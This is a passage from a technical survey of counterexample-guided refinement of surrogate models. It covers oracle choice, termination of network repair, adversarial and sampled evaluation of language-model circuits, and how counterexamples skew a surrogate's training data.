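2. The learner goes through the members of its proposed set in increasing order, up to *c*, and proposes each one as a set of its own.
3. The first of these one-element sets that the verifier rejects contains the smallest counterexample.

Suppose the target is {2, 3, 8}, the learner proposes {2, 3, 5, 8, 13} and the verifier returns 13. The learner then tries {2}, {3} and {5}, and the verifier rejects {5}.

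The proof assumes a complete verifier, a learner that may propose one-element sets, and an order with only finitely many numbers below *c*. It also doesn't account for the computation the extra queries require. In a refinement loop, the learner can replace the one-element sets with membership queries, running the network on each earlier input. This works in principle if every field has finitely many values, but a form with 10^20 possible applications may have far too many earlier inputs to try. With continuous features, there may be no smallest counterexample. For example, if the models disagree exactly when income is above $50,000, there is no lowest income on which they disagree.

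Restricting the search is more harmful. Jha and Seshia also considered an oracle that returns only counterexamples smaller than some number already known to be in the target. Suppose a network approves all loans up to some limit, and the surrogate's limit is too high. Every loan the surrogate wrongly approves is then larger than any the network approves, so this oracle never returns a counterexample. A fixed bound on the size of counterexamples also makes some families impossible to learn.

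The restricted oracle can help a learner with limited memory. Its replies depend on the largest example so far, and Jha and Seshia construct a family of sets for which the learner can use those replies to recover examples it no longer stores. With unlimited memory, the restricted oracle is strictly weaker than the unrestricted one. A surrogate learner normally keeps all its data, so it gains nothing from such a restriction.

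### Random counterexamples

These results are about what a loop can eventually learn, but the number of rounds it needs can still differ greatly between oracles, even for a very simple class. Suppose a network approves exactly one of *n* types of application, and each surrogate must also approve exactly one. A wrong surrogate disagrees with the network on two types, the one it approves and the one the network approves.

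An adversary can always return the type that the surrogate approves. This rules out only that type, so the learner may make *n* − 1 wrong guesses (999 for 1,000 types) before a single candidate remains. If a fair coin decides between the two types, each wrong guess has an even chance of revealing the answer. The learner then makes at most two wrong guesses on average, and the chance that ten wrong guesses all fail to reveal the answer is about one in a thousand.

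The adversary has an advantage only when each surrogate must approve one type. Chase and Freitag (2019), in *Bounds in Query Learning*, point out that a learner allowed to guess the empty set gets the answer immediately. A decision tree can make this guess with a single "reject" leaf. It then disagrees with the network only on the type the network approves, so any counterexample reveals that type.

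Angluin and Dohrn proved that a learner choosing among *n* possible surrogates needs at most log₂ *n* equivalence queries on average if the counterexamples are random, the learner knows their distribution, and one of the surrogates matches the network. For a million surrogates, that limit is about 20 queries. If the counterexamples aren't random, some classes of surrogates require a number of queries proportional to *n*.

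Chase and Freitag replaced log₂ *n* with a bound proportional to the Littlestone dimension, which is never larger than log₂ *n* and can be much smaller. The Littlestone dimension is the greatest depth of a complete tree of yes-or-no questions about inputs in which every path of answers fits some member of the class. For example, the class of one-element sets has dimension 1, however many types there are, because a "yes" identifies the set and leaves no later question with two possible answers.

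In April 2026, Braverman and colleagues extended this bound to all symmetric counterexample generators. A generator is symmetric if swapping the surrogate and the target doesn't change its choice of counterexample, or the distribution of that choice. Random draws are symmetric, and so is returning the first disagreement in a fixed list, such as words from shortest to longest. The adversary in the one-element example isn't symmetric, because it always picks the learner's type rather than the target's.

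The proof uses the set *V* of surrogates that fit every counterexample so far. The proposed surrogate and the target give different labels on any new counterexample, and more than half of *V* can agree with at most one of these labels. A round is bad if more than half of *V* agrees with the target's label, because those surrogates survive. For any two surrogates, the chance of a bad round when the learner proposes the first and the target is the second, plus the chance with the roles reversed, is at most 1. A bad round therefore has probability at most a half if the learner draws its proposal from the same distribution as the target. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some distribution of proposals achieves this against every target, so each round has at least an even chance of cutting *V* by half or more. The same argument with the Littlestone dimension in place of the size of *V* gives the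 sharper bound.

When counterexamples are random, the learner doesn't need to randomise. In the one-element case, Braverman and colleagues' rule amounts to guessing the rarest type first. The counterexample is then at least as likely to be of the network's type as of the learner's.

This rule fails if there are infinitely many types, because none is the rarest. Suppose type 1 has probability 1/2, type 2 has 1/4, and so on. If the learner guesses type 1 and the network approves type 20, the chance that the counterexample is type 20 is one in 524,289. Braverman and colleagues use such a case to show that no bound on the average number of rounds can hold for every target in an infinite class. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) recovers a bound by drawing the target at random too, but a user's particular network may still be an unlucky target.

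Even for a finite class, the algorithms are hard to use on trees. With 20 features and nine possible thresholds for each, there are about 1.6 × 10^18 ways to fill in a tree of depth three. The logarithmic bound is only about 60 rounds, but the learner would have to compare all the trees that still fit its data. It would also have to know how the oracle chooses counterexamples, and Braverman and colleagues leave relaxing this requirement as an open problem.

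An oracle could instead be designed to choose the most instructive counterexamples, meaning the smallest set that together rules out every wrong surrogate. Jha and Seshia proved that finding this set is NP-hard, even when there are finitely many inputs and possible surrogates.

### Termination when repairing a network

The most-violating counterexample has a clearer theoretical advantage in network repair, where the loop changes a network until it meets a specification. Boetius and colleagues proved that worst-case counterexamples guarantee termination for linear models when the specification is also linear and covers a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box. The worst violation of a linear model always lies at a corner of the region. Once the learner corrects the model at a corner, later corrections must keep it correct there, so the loop needs at most one correction per corner. This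 limit is weak, because a box with 20 features has more than a million corners. The proof also covers single ReLU units on a box.

For whole neural networks on a bounded region, nobody has settled whether the refinement loop always terminates. On an unbounded region, it may run forever even if the oracle always returns the worst counterexample.

With arbitrary counterexamples, the loop can run forever even for a model with one parameter. In the example that Boetius and colleagues constructed, the model's output is θ − *x*, which must not be negative for any *x* between 0 and 1. The correct solution is θ = 1. The learner starts at θ = 0 and always chooses the θ closest to zero that satisfies the constraint at every counterexample so far, which means setting θ to the largest *x* it has received. In round *N*, the verifier returns

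*x* = 1/2 − 1/(*N* + 2).

The first counterexample is 1/6, so θ becomes 1/6. The next ones are 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, and by round 98 θ is still only 0.49. Every *x* is a counterexample because it is larger than the current θ, but θ never gets past 1/2.

A verifier searching for the worst violation returns *x* = 1 in the first round, which solves the problem. With uniformly random counterexamples, each round halves the remaining distance to 1 on average, and θ comes within 0.001 of the solution after about eight rounds. It would almost certainly never reach 1 exactly, so the loop needs a tolerance to stop.

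The learner also contributes to the failure by making the smallest possible correction. If it had to satisfy each constraint by a margin of 0.0001, θ would rise by more than 0.0001 in every round, and the loop would end within 10,000 rounds whichever counterexamples the verifier returned. Boetius and colleagues used a margin of this size in most of their experiments.

### Experiments with two verifiers and a falsifier

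Boetius and colleagues tested whether the theoretical advantage matters in practice. They ran the same solver in two modes, either stopping at the first counterexample or continuing until it found the most-violating one. A third method started with a gradient falsifier, a form of PGD with ten random starts, and used the first-found solver only when the falsifier found nothing more. All three returned one counterexample at a time, so the comparison concerns the quality of counterexamples, not their number.

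The repairs covered four kinds of network. The MNIST network had to keep its labels under small changes to 25 images of digits, with a different group of images in each repair. The ACAS Xu networks give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, and each one violated the same safety rule. The CollisionDetection network predicts whether two particles will collide, and the index networks predict where a key lies in a database. The table shows the share of repairs that succeeded:

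| Network | Repairs | Worst counterexample | First found | Falsifier, then first found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82.5% | 100% | Not reported |
| CollisionDetection | 100 | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% | 94% |

Repair usually took fewer rounds with worst-case counterexamples, except on the index networks, where the number was the same. But on the larger MNIST and ACAS Xu networks, each search for the worst counterexample took so much longer that repair with the first one found was usually faster overall. Some repairs with worst-case counterexamples reached the three-hour limit. On the two smaller kinds of network, the total times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

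On MNIST, the falsifier was about ten times faster than the first-found solver, and some of its counterexamples had larger violations. Repairs that started with the falsifier were the fastest in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for the first-found solver alone and none for the worst-case solver alone. On ACAS Xu, it generally found no counterexamples. Another falsifier, SpecAttack, was about ten times faster than the solver there, but it sometimes increased the number of rounds or made the final solver runs slower.

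No repair showed signs of running forever. Repairs failed either because they ran out of time or because a correction could not remove a counterexample. The choice of oracle made little difference to the quality of the repaired networks. Median accuracy on MNIST was between 97.4 and 97.5 per cent for every method.

For linear regression models, Boetius and colleagues removed the search for counterexamples. Their models had one input, so each requirement applied to an interval with two endpoints. They made every endpoint a constraint and solved for the best model directly. At the stricter error limit, 72 per cent of the models met their specification, compared with 58 and 30 per cent for two counterexample loops, which had limits of two and five rounds.

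### From repair to surrogates

The corner argument also works for a linear surrogate of a ReLU network. The network is linear within each of finitely many regions, and these regions stay fixed because the loop changes only the surrogate. The largest gap |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| is therefore at a corner of some region. If the solver always returns such a corner, and the learner keeps the gap within the tolerance at all earlier corners, the loop must end, either with a surrogate that is within the tolerance everywhere or with a set of counterexamples that no linear surrogate can fit. An oracle that returns a point with the largest gap is also symmetric if it breaks ties consistently, because swapping the two models doesn't change the gap.

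For a decision tree with class labels, neither argument applies. The oracle ranks disagreements by the network's margin, which measures the network's confidence, not how far the tree's threshold is from the correct one. Suppose a network approves every loan from $0 to $40,000, in whole dollars, and is most confident at $12,000, with its confidence falling steadily above that. The tree approves loans up to a threshold, which starts at $0 and moves to the largest loan the learner has seen approved. The worst-case oracle returns $12,000, then $12,001, then $12,002, and needs 28,001 counterexamples to reach $40,000. An oracle that picks disagreements uniformly at random needs about 11 on average.

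As in the earlier two-input example, a better learner would avoid the problem. If it always proposed the middle threshold of those that still fit its data, each counterexample would rule out at least half of them, and it would make at most 15 wrong guesses with any oracle.

When the surrogate is a small tree, returning the first counterexample found is probably a better choice than the timing results from repair indicate. Saving a round of repair saves a lot of time because the network has to be retrained each round, but relearning a tree with eight leaves takes very little time. Saving rounds matters more for learners with slow updates, such as L* with a large table.

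If the set of possible inputs is finite, there are only finitely many different trees, so refinement terminates with any complete oracle if the learner never proposes a tree that contradicts its data. But a small tree often can't match the network, so the learner has to leave some disagreements uncorrected, possibly including counterexamples it has already received. An oracle that always returns the worst disagreement may then return the same application every round, while random draws continue to produce others. To keep a worst-case search useful, the oracle has to exclude applications it has already returned, or the learner has to give them more weight.

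## Choosing an oracle for language models and circuits

A circuit is a subset of a language model's parts that supposedly carries out one task. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 MLP layers, which process each token separately. *MechRL* (2026) treats these parts as the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever one part's output feeds into another, and a circuit keeps only some of these edges. A replacement model swaps some of the network's layers for units that are easier to read. These units can come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features.

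For both kinds of surrogate, the oracle searches over prompts made of discrete tokens, so it can't take a small step from "necklace" towards "ring". The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the query needs a tolerance, as it does for other numerical outputs.

### Disagreement under an ablation

A circuit can't run alone, because its parts need input from the parts left out. An ablation supplies substitute values, which may be zeros, averages over many prompts, or values from a second, "corrupted" prompt. The last option is called resample ablation. Write *M*(*x*) for the model's output on prompt *x*, and *C*(*x*, *x̃*) for the circuit's output when the missing parts take their values from the corrupted prompt *x̃*. The disagreement query is then:

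Are there *x* and *x̃* in *D* such that KL(*M*(*x*) ‖ *C*(*x*, *x̃*)) > ε?

The KL divergence of *Q* from *P* is the sum of *P*(*v*) ln(*P*(*v*)/*Q*(*v*)) over all tokens *v*. If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives it a probability of 55 per cent, and a divergence of 8.83 means about one in 6,800. A counterexample is a pair of prompts. Changing the ablation changes the surrogate.

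Other measures use less of the output. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, take the difference *m* between the scores of the correct token and one wrong token, and define faithfulness as

(*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty circuit)).

A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model on this difference. The circuit could still assign the highest probability to a third token that is unlikely under the model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) also uses a "hard" measure, which checks whether the circuit and the model predict the same token.

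### Average and worst-case divergence

A direct search for the inputs on which circuits fail comes from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested three published circuits:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** GPT-2 small reads that Tiffany and Sean went to the house and Sean gave a basketball to someone, and should continue with "Tiffany".
- **Greater-than:** GPT-2 small reads that a dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16–, and should continue with a number above 94.
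- **Docstring:** a four-layer model should name the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

They searched by random sampling, drawing 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts from each task's templates and measuring the KL divergence on all million pairs. In a second experiment, they matched each corrupted prompt to its clean one, as in the original datasets. In IOI, for example, both prompts then had the same place and object.

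| Circuit | Any pair: mean | Any pair: maximum | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Much of the divergence in the first experiment depends on the ablation, since matching the prompts cut the mean IOI divergence by almost 90%. The matched pairs are a fairer test of the circuits as published, but even with them the largest IOI divergence was 15 times the mean. In several of the worst matched cases, the model correctly predicted the recipient while the circuit confidently predicted the giver.

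The corrupted prompt can also cause the failure. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs in the first experiment shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit usually predicted "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it.

The greater-than circuit shows how much the measure matters. In the worst unmatched pair, with a divergence of 5.31, the model and circuit both ranked 95 first. In the worst matched pair, with a divergence of only 0.60, the model ranked 30 first and the circuit ranked 21 first. The hard measure would count only the second pair as a disagreement, although 30 and 21 are both valid answers.

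Sampling can bound a percentile of the divergence, though not its maximum. With 95 per cent confidence, the largest divergence in 300 independent draws is at least the true 99th percentile, by the same calculation as for a clean sampling test. With 1,049 draws, the sample's 99.5th percentile gives the same confidence and usually a tighter bound. The million unmatched pairs reuse the same prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively count them as 1,000 draws.

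### Certified circuits

A verifier can replace the sample with a proof over a continuous region, so far for small image networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) start from the whole network and try to remove one component at a time, working back from the output. For each removal, they give the verifier α,β-CROWN the full network and the reduced circuit with a shared input, and it tries to prove that the two scores for the correct class differ by at most a tolerance δ throughout small boxes around three images. They remove the component if the proof succeeds and keep it otherwise.

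For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a cheap check that compared the scores only on the three images themselves. They then gave the finished circuits to the verifier:

| Task | Components | Time with cheap check | Share of these circuits that failed verification | Time with verifier | Mean circuit size, cheap check and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 90.5% | 3 min | 5.8 and 6.8 |
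| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 0.31 s | 80.8% | 10 min | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 72.4% | 17 min | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 53.5% | 50 min | 16.5 and 19.2 |

These failure rates exclude the 1 to 5 per cent of final checks that the verifier left undecided at its limit of 45 seconds per query. They also apply to a very weak form of sampling, since three fixed images provide little evidence about the boxes around them. Random draws or a gradient search inside the boxes might have rejected many of the same circuits in far less time.

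The size of the boxes matters too. On MNIST, 54 per cent of the circuits from the faster check failed when each pixel could change by 0.005, and all of them failed at 0.05. At that size, the verified circuits kept almost 29 of the 31 neurons on average, so they were hardly simpler than the network.

In these experiments the missing parts always output zero. Hadad and colleagues also tried to certify circuits against every value that the missing parts could take on inputs from a continuous region. Between 42 and 62 per cent of the circuits found by setting the missing parts to zero failed this check, as did 37 to 67 per cent of those found by setting them to their average values.

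Even with an exact oracle, removing parts one at a time can leave a circuit larger than necessary. Suppose three units compute ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x*) and *x*, and the network outputs the first minus the second plus the third. For *x* between 0 and 1, the output is *x*. Removing any single unit changes the output, so the procedure keeps all three, even though removing the first two together would leave it unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit must match the network for all inputs and all substitute values at once, as long as the substitute values cover the input region and can be combined freely.

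Applying this method to a language model would be much harder. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers, so the number of removals would be manageable, but transformers are still very hard to verify. A continuous region also fits text poorly. The verifier could search a box around the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens, but most points in the box would not correspond to any text, and a small box might contain no other prompt.

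### Sampling prompts

Random sampling from templates needs no gradients and supports statistical bounds, but it can only find disagreements on prompts that the templates can generate. The IOI data contain eight objects, and prompts with "kiss" and "necklace" gave especially large divergences, but drawing more samples would not show what happens with a ninth object.

A small change to a template can make a circuit unfaithful. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people, across three language models. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other. In 43 pairs both circuits remained faithful, in 86 only one did, and in seven neither did. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and must say what a particular box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of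 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. An oracle limited to questions about the first object would have missed this failure.

Sampling from a corpus of ordinary text avoids the narrow wording of templates. It suits a replacement model that should imitate the network on all text. For a circuit, most passages would lie outside the task, so the oracle would need a reliable way to select the relevant ones.

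### Gradient-guided token substitution

Gradients can still guide a search over tokens if the oracle uses them to rank substitutions instead of taking small steps. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the idea behind HotFlip, an early method of this kind. Represent each position in the prompt by a vector with a 1 for the token present and a 0 for every other token. For an objective *J*, such as the KL divergence between model and circuit, the estimated effect of replacing token *v* at position *t* with token *w* is

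∂*J*/∂*x*(*t*, *w*) − ∂*J*/∂*x*(*t*, *v*).

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible substitution. Testing them all directly on a 15-token prompt would take about 750,000 runs of each model, since GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. But the estimate assumes that the objective changes linearly from one token to another, so the oracle has to run both models on the most promising candidates and keep the best.

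*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar search to readable units. The search replaces one token of the prompt or adds one at the end, and looks for changes in which units are active. The change in active units has no useful gradient, so the search ranks candidates by the gradient of a smooth substitute and then scores them on the real measure. An oracle for circuits could do the same, ranking substitutions by their effect on the KL divergence and accepting only those that change the predicted token. But the paper tests how stable the units are, so its results don't show how often this search would find disagreements between a network and its replacement.

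Unrestricted substitution can also produce inputs outside the task. If it replaces "Tiffany" with a verb, the sentence no longer has a correct recipient, and the circuit was never meant to explain such sentences. The oracle can avoid this by allowing only suitable tokens at each position, such as names or objects. When a position allows only eight objects, trying all eight is simpler than estimating their effects.

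### Language models as proposers

A language model can propose meaningful inputs that no template contains. *Generative Adversarial Loops* (Oj, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to methods that reduce the computing resources needed to run language models. The surrogate is the original model with an approximation, such as discarding most of what the model has stored about earlier text. This surrogate is no easier to understand than the original, but the oracle still searches for prompts on which the two differ.

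For long texts, the proposer writes a program that generates prompts instead of writing the prompts directly. The program creates the information needed for the answer and then hides it in a long text, so the correct answer is known. A proposal counts only if the full model does well on it and the approximation does worse by a set margin. One program put a current ledger in the middle of the text and an old one, clearly marked as outdated, at the end. When asked about the current ledger, the full model scored 0.93 and the compressed model scored 0.35.

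With the small model GPT Luna as proposer, finding a failure with a gap of 0.5 for this compression method cost $0.20 on average. Smaller models were often better proposers than larger ones from the same companies, which struggled with the same instructions. Oj and colleagues suggest using the cost of finding a failure as a measure of robustness. This measure is useful for comparing methods under the same search, but the cost might be much lower with a different proposer or better instructions.

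A program is also a more informative counterexample than a single prompt, because it describes a family of failures. For the IOI circuit, a proposer could read the worst prompts, guess that romantic gifts cause the failures, and test this with a generator that has many new gifts. The requirement that the full model does well should then be dropped, since a circuit has to reproduce the model's mistakes too.

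In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the learner rather than the oracle. The model writes regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The oracle compares each expression exactly with the target by converting both into automata. The experiments therefore don't test language models as proposers of counterexamples, but they help to decide what a proposer should return.

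On the hardest group of simple expressions, the learner succeeded in 3.2 per cent of runs with random examples and 23.8 per cent with counterexamples. When it could also reflect on its errors and repair its proposals, it succeeded in 38.1 per cent. The counterexamples were clusters, patterns that can each stand for many similar strings, so part of the gain may come from the clustering. In a separate test on expressions of medium difficulty, clustering raised the success rate from 47.6 to 85.7 per cent. This result supports asking a proposer for a family of prompts, at least when the learner is itself a language model.

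### Evaluation and refinement

Only some of these searches have corrected a surrogate:

| Search | Source | Surrogate | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of prompts | uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | Circuits in small language models | Evaluation only |
| Variants of a task | Rai and colleagues | Circuits in three language models | Evaluation only |
| Token substitution | *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* | Readable units | Evaluation only |
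| Verifier | Hadad and colleagues | Circuits in image networks | Decides each removal |
| Programs written by a language model | Oj and colleagues | Approximate versions of language models | Two rounds of refinement |
| Exact comparison of automata | Liu and colleagues | Regular expressions | Many rounds of refinement |

The verifier's loop uses only the verdict, not the counterexample. *MechRL* also uses a divergence as a reward for removing the right edges while it builds a circuit, but it doesn't search for new prompts on which the circuit fails.

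Oj and colleagues' loop comes closest to refining a language model's surrogate with counterexamples found by search. For one compression method, the loop first found prompts on which the compressed model scored 0.25, and a coding agent changed the method until the model scored 0.85 on them. In the second round, the loop found new prompts on which the changed method scored 0.25, and a further change raised this to 1.00. The score on the first set also rose, to 0.95. The average on a standard benchmark rose from 0.750 to 0.768 after the first round but fell to 0.758 after the second, so correcting the second set of failures lost some of the earlier gain on the benchmark.

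A similar loop for circuits would need a learner that can respond to a single counterexample. Common discovery methods score each edge on every prompt, average the scores and keep the highest-ranked edges. In a set of 600 prompts, one added counterexample would barely change the average. The learner could instead try restoring each missing edge separately on the counterexample and keep the one that reduces the divergence most. It would then have to retest the earlier prompts, because adding a part to a circuit can make it less faithful. In the three-unit example, the third unit alone matches the network, and adding either of the others breaks the match.

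## How the oracle's choice of inputs shapes the surrogate

One extra prompt among 600 barely changes a circuit, but hundreds of counterexamples can change a small decision tree considerably. As counterexamples accumulate, the training data become less like the inputs the network normally receives and more like those the oracle tends to find.

Suppose a bank fits its tree to 10,000 past applications, and the oracle adds 500 counterexamples from a region that contains one application in 1,000. The original data include about ten applications from this region, so the region now accounts for 510 of 10,500 examples, or 4.9 per cent, which is about 49 times its natural share.

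The extra weight matters because the tree has a limited number of leaves. Suppose the learner can add only one more split, and the tree is still wrong on all of the rare region and on a common group that makes up 3 per cent of applications. Correcting the common group removes 300 errors from the training data, while correcting the rare region removes 510. A learner that minimises training errors will therefore correct the rare region, and the tree will still disagree with the network on 3 per cent of real applications. Correcting the common group instead would have reduced this to 0.1 per cent.

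The bank can't see the problem in the training data, where the chosen tree has a fidelity of 97.1 per cent and the alternative 95.1 per cent. To see it, the bank needs real applications that the learner has never used.

The two corrections compete only because the tree is too small for both. Every counterexample has the network's label, so a surrogate that can represent the network exactly can fit every region at once. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes a method that extracts exact copies of decision trees, and L* grew by thousands of states in the Tomita comparison. For smaller surrogates, *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, which is the part of the input space that the surrogate has to describe. Reducing coverage allows higher fidelity at the same complexity. Counterexamples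 from unusual regions increase coverage, which lowers the fidelity that the same eight leaves can reach.

### The habits of the four oracles

Random sampling distorts the data least, because it finds disagreements in proportion to their frequency. The tree becomes accurate on common kinds of application but probably has no separate rules for rare ones. Its split thresholds also depend on the sampling distribution. If incomes are drawn uniformly up to $1 million, the tree may split at $600,000, which is useless to a lender whose applicants earn about $60,000.

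Even random sampling causes some distortion if the learner receives only the draws on which the models disagree. Keeping the other draws avoids this without running the network again, but it makes the training set much larger. For example, finding 500 counterexamples in a region with probability 0.001 takes about 500,000 draws. The region makes up about 0.1% of that full set, which matches its probability.

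Counterexamples from gradient search tend to lie just across the network's decision boundary, often on an edge of the leaf's box, where the projection stopped the search. The tree may therefore end up with three splits on loan amount between $37,000 and $38,000 and only a crude rule for applications far from the boundary.

Training on data from near the network's boundary can also shift the surrogate's boundary away from it. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) studies this with counterfactuals, which show the smallest change that would get a rejected application approved. Suppose the network approves incomes of $50,000 or more. If an applicant earning $30,000 is rejected, the counterfactual is an income of $50,000. A learner that places its threshold midway between the two will set it at $40,000 and wrongly approve applicants who earn from $40,000 to just under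 $50,000.

The experiments used neural-network surrogates and four tabular datasets, two of them about credit. When the learner treated counterfactuals as ordinary approved examples, fidelity on natural test data was 89 to 92 per cent after 400 queries. A modified loss raised fidelity to between 94 and 99 per cent. It penalises a counterfactual only if the surrogate's approval probability for it is below a set value, usually 0.5, so the surrogate doesn't have to approve it confidently. With this loss, the disagreement rate on credit-card default data fell from 11 to 1 per cent for natural inputs but only from 5 to 4 per cent for uniform ones. These results compare two ways of using counterfactuals, so they don't show whether a surrogate trained without any would have done better.

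*Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also improved fidelity by treating counterfactuals as less representative samples of both classes. *RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach for auditors who have few records and can't query the network while building the surrogate.

A fuzzer's counterexamples resemble its seeds. If 500 mutants come from one applicant with an income of $52,000 and differ only in loan amount, the learner may isolate them with a rule for incomes between $51,500 and $52,500. The tree becomes accurate near the seeds and on inputs that trigger unusual activations, but it may stay inaccurate for groups of applicants not represented among the seeds.

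The most-violating counterexample often lies at the edge of the search domain, as the corner (1, 1) did in the two-input example. Refining the credit tree with such counterexamples might add a rule for incomes above $149,000 combined with loans above $39,000 but leave its thresholds for ordinary applicants unchanged. If a solver instead stops at the first disagreement, the counterexample it returns depends on the order in which it splits the problem, and successive runs may return nearly identical applications.

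Only the boundary shift in this account comes from measurements. The credit rules are inferences from where each oracle searches.

### Measurements before and after refinement

The closest experiment on the effect of the search method used an object detector for self-driving cars, not a readable surrogate. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) trained the detector on 1,500 computer-generated road scenes. They then varied 14 settings of the image generator, such as car positions and brightness, to find scenes that the detector got wrong. They retrained it separately on 750 counterexamples from each of four sampling methods.

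The choice of method clearly affected the detector's performance. On a test set with counterexamples from all four methods, the detector trained on counterexamples from evenly spread samples found 88 per cent of the cars. The detector trained on counterexamples from an adaptive method, which changes its sampling distribution as it goes, found 79 per cent. However, the second detector had the highest precision, the share of detections that are correct, on the adaptive method's own counterexamples, with 61 per cent compared with 56 per cent for the first.

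Dreossi and colleagues also ran three rounds of refinement with uniform sampling, adding counterexamples equal to between 8 and 50 per cent of the original training set. This table gives the precision of the best detector from each round:

| Detector | Original test set | Counterexamples from round 1 | From round 2 | From round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 98.5% | 69.6% | – | – |
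| After round 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | – |
| After round 2 | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| After round 3 | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Precision on the original test set never fell more than 0.2 percentage points below its starting value, whatever the share of counterexamples. This is good evidence that refinement need not harm performance on ordinary inputs, but the conditions were favourable. The counterexamples were realistic scenes from the same generator as the test set, and the detector had far more capacity than a tree with eight leaves. The experiment also measured accuracy against true labels, not fidelity to another model.

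Extra inputs can also help when the surrogate is a decision tree. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) presents a method that samples new inputs while growing the tree and has the black box label them. Tests on held-out data showed that this greatly reduced overfitting in the larger trees. However, the method uses these samples to choose splits and doesn't search for inputs on which the tree and the black box disagree.

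### How realistic generated inputs are

The detector's favourable result depended on realistic scenes, which many search methods don't produce. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compares five tools that search for misclassified images. Two people judged whether each image was valid. Where they agreed, they judged 96 per cent of the handwritten digits and 81 per cent of the house numbers valid on average.

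A valid generated image may no longer show what the original showed. Of the house-number images that one tool, Sinvad, produced, 90 per cent were valid, but only 9 per cent of the valid ones still showed the original digit. This is a serious problem for a tester who relies on the original label, but not in a refinement loop, where the network supplies the label.

Automatic filters are an imperfect substitute for human judgement. The two in the study agreed with people 78 per cent of the time. They rejected nearly two-thirds of DeepXplore's digits, often because the background was not completely black, although people accepted them. On photographs of objects they accepted everything, including the 40 per cent of Sinvad's images that people rejected. An oracle with such a filter could discard useful counterexamples and still return meaningless ones.

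Searching through a generative model doesn't guarantee realistic inputs either. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) tests three kinds of generator. On CIFAR-10, people accepted between 31 and 62 per cent of the images that caused misclassifications. Diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, did best, but they took 1.9 seconds per image while the others took about two milliseconds. Generating 100,000 candidates would therefore take 53 hours instead of three or four minutes.

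These studies all concern images. Credit records are easier than images to check against validity constraints, but a record can satisfy every constraint and still not match anyone who would apply for credit.

### Evidence from distillation

Research on knowledge distillation also helps judge the effect of unrealistic inputs, because it compares students that learn from the same teacher but on different data. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a student to match the combined predictions of five image networks. With ordinary flips and crops of the training images, the student agreed with its teacher on 84.5 per cent of test images. The best alternative, blending pairs of images, raised this to only 86 per cent. Adding noise or images from a different distribution made every measure worse.

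More data also made the teacher harder to match on the training set. When Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images, a student with the same architecture as its teacher matched it on only 95 per cent of the training data. Agreement on test images rose but stayed below 80 per cent. Combining strong image changes lowered training agreement to 60 per cent but gave better test agreement than some gentler changes. A surrogate that fits its counterexamples poorly may therefore match the network better on ordinary inputs.

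These students had enough capacity to copy their teachers, but training failed to find the right weights. When training started close enough to the teacher's final weights, agreement reached nearly 100 per cent. A small tree loses fidelity for a different reason, so the figures don't predict how much an eight-leaf tree would lose.

Stanton and colleagues also included a control that would be useful for surrogates. Students trained to imitate a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did, because accurate models agree on most inputs. The bank could fit a second tree to another credit network and check how much better the first tree matches the original network than the second tree does.

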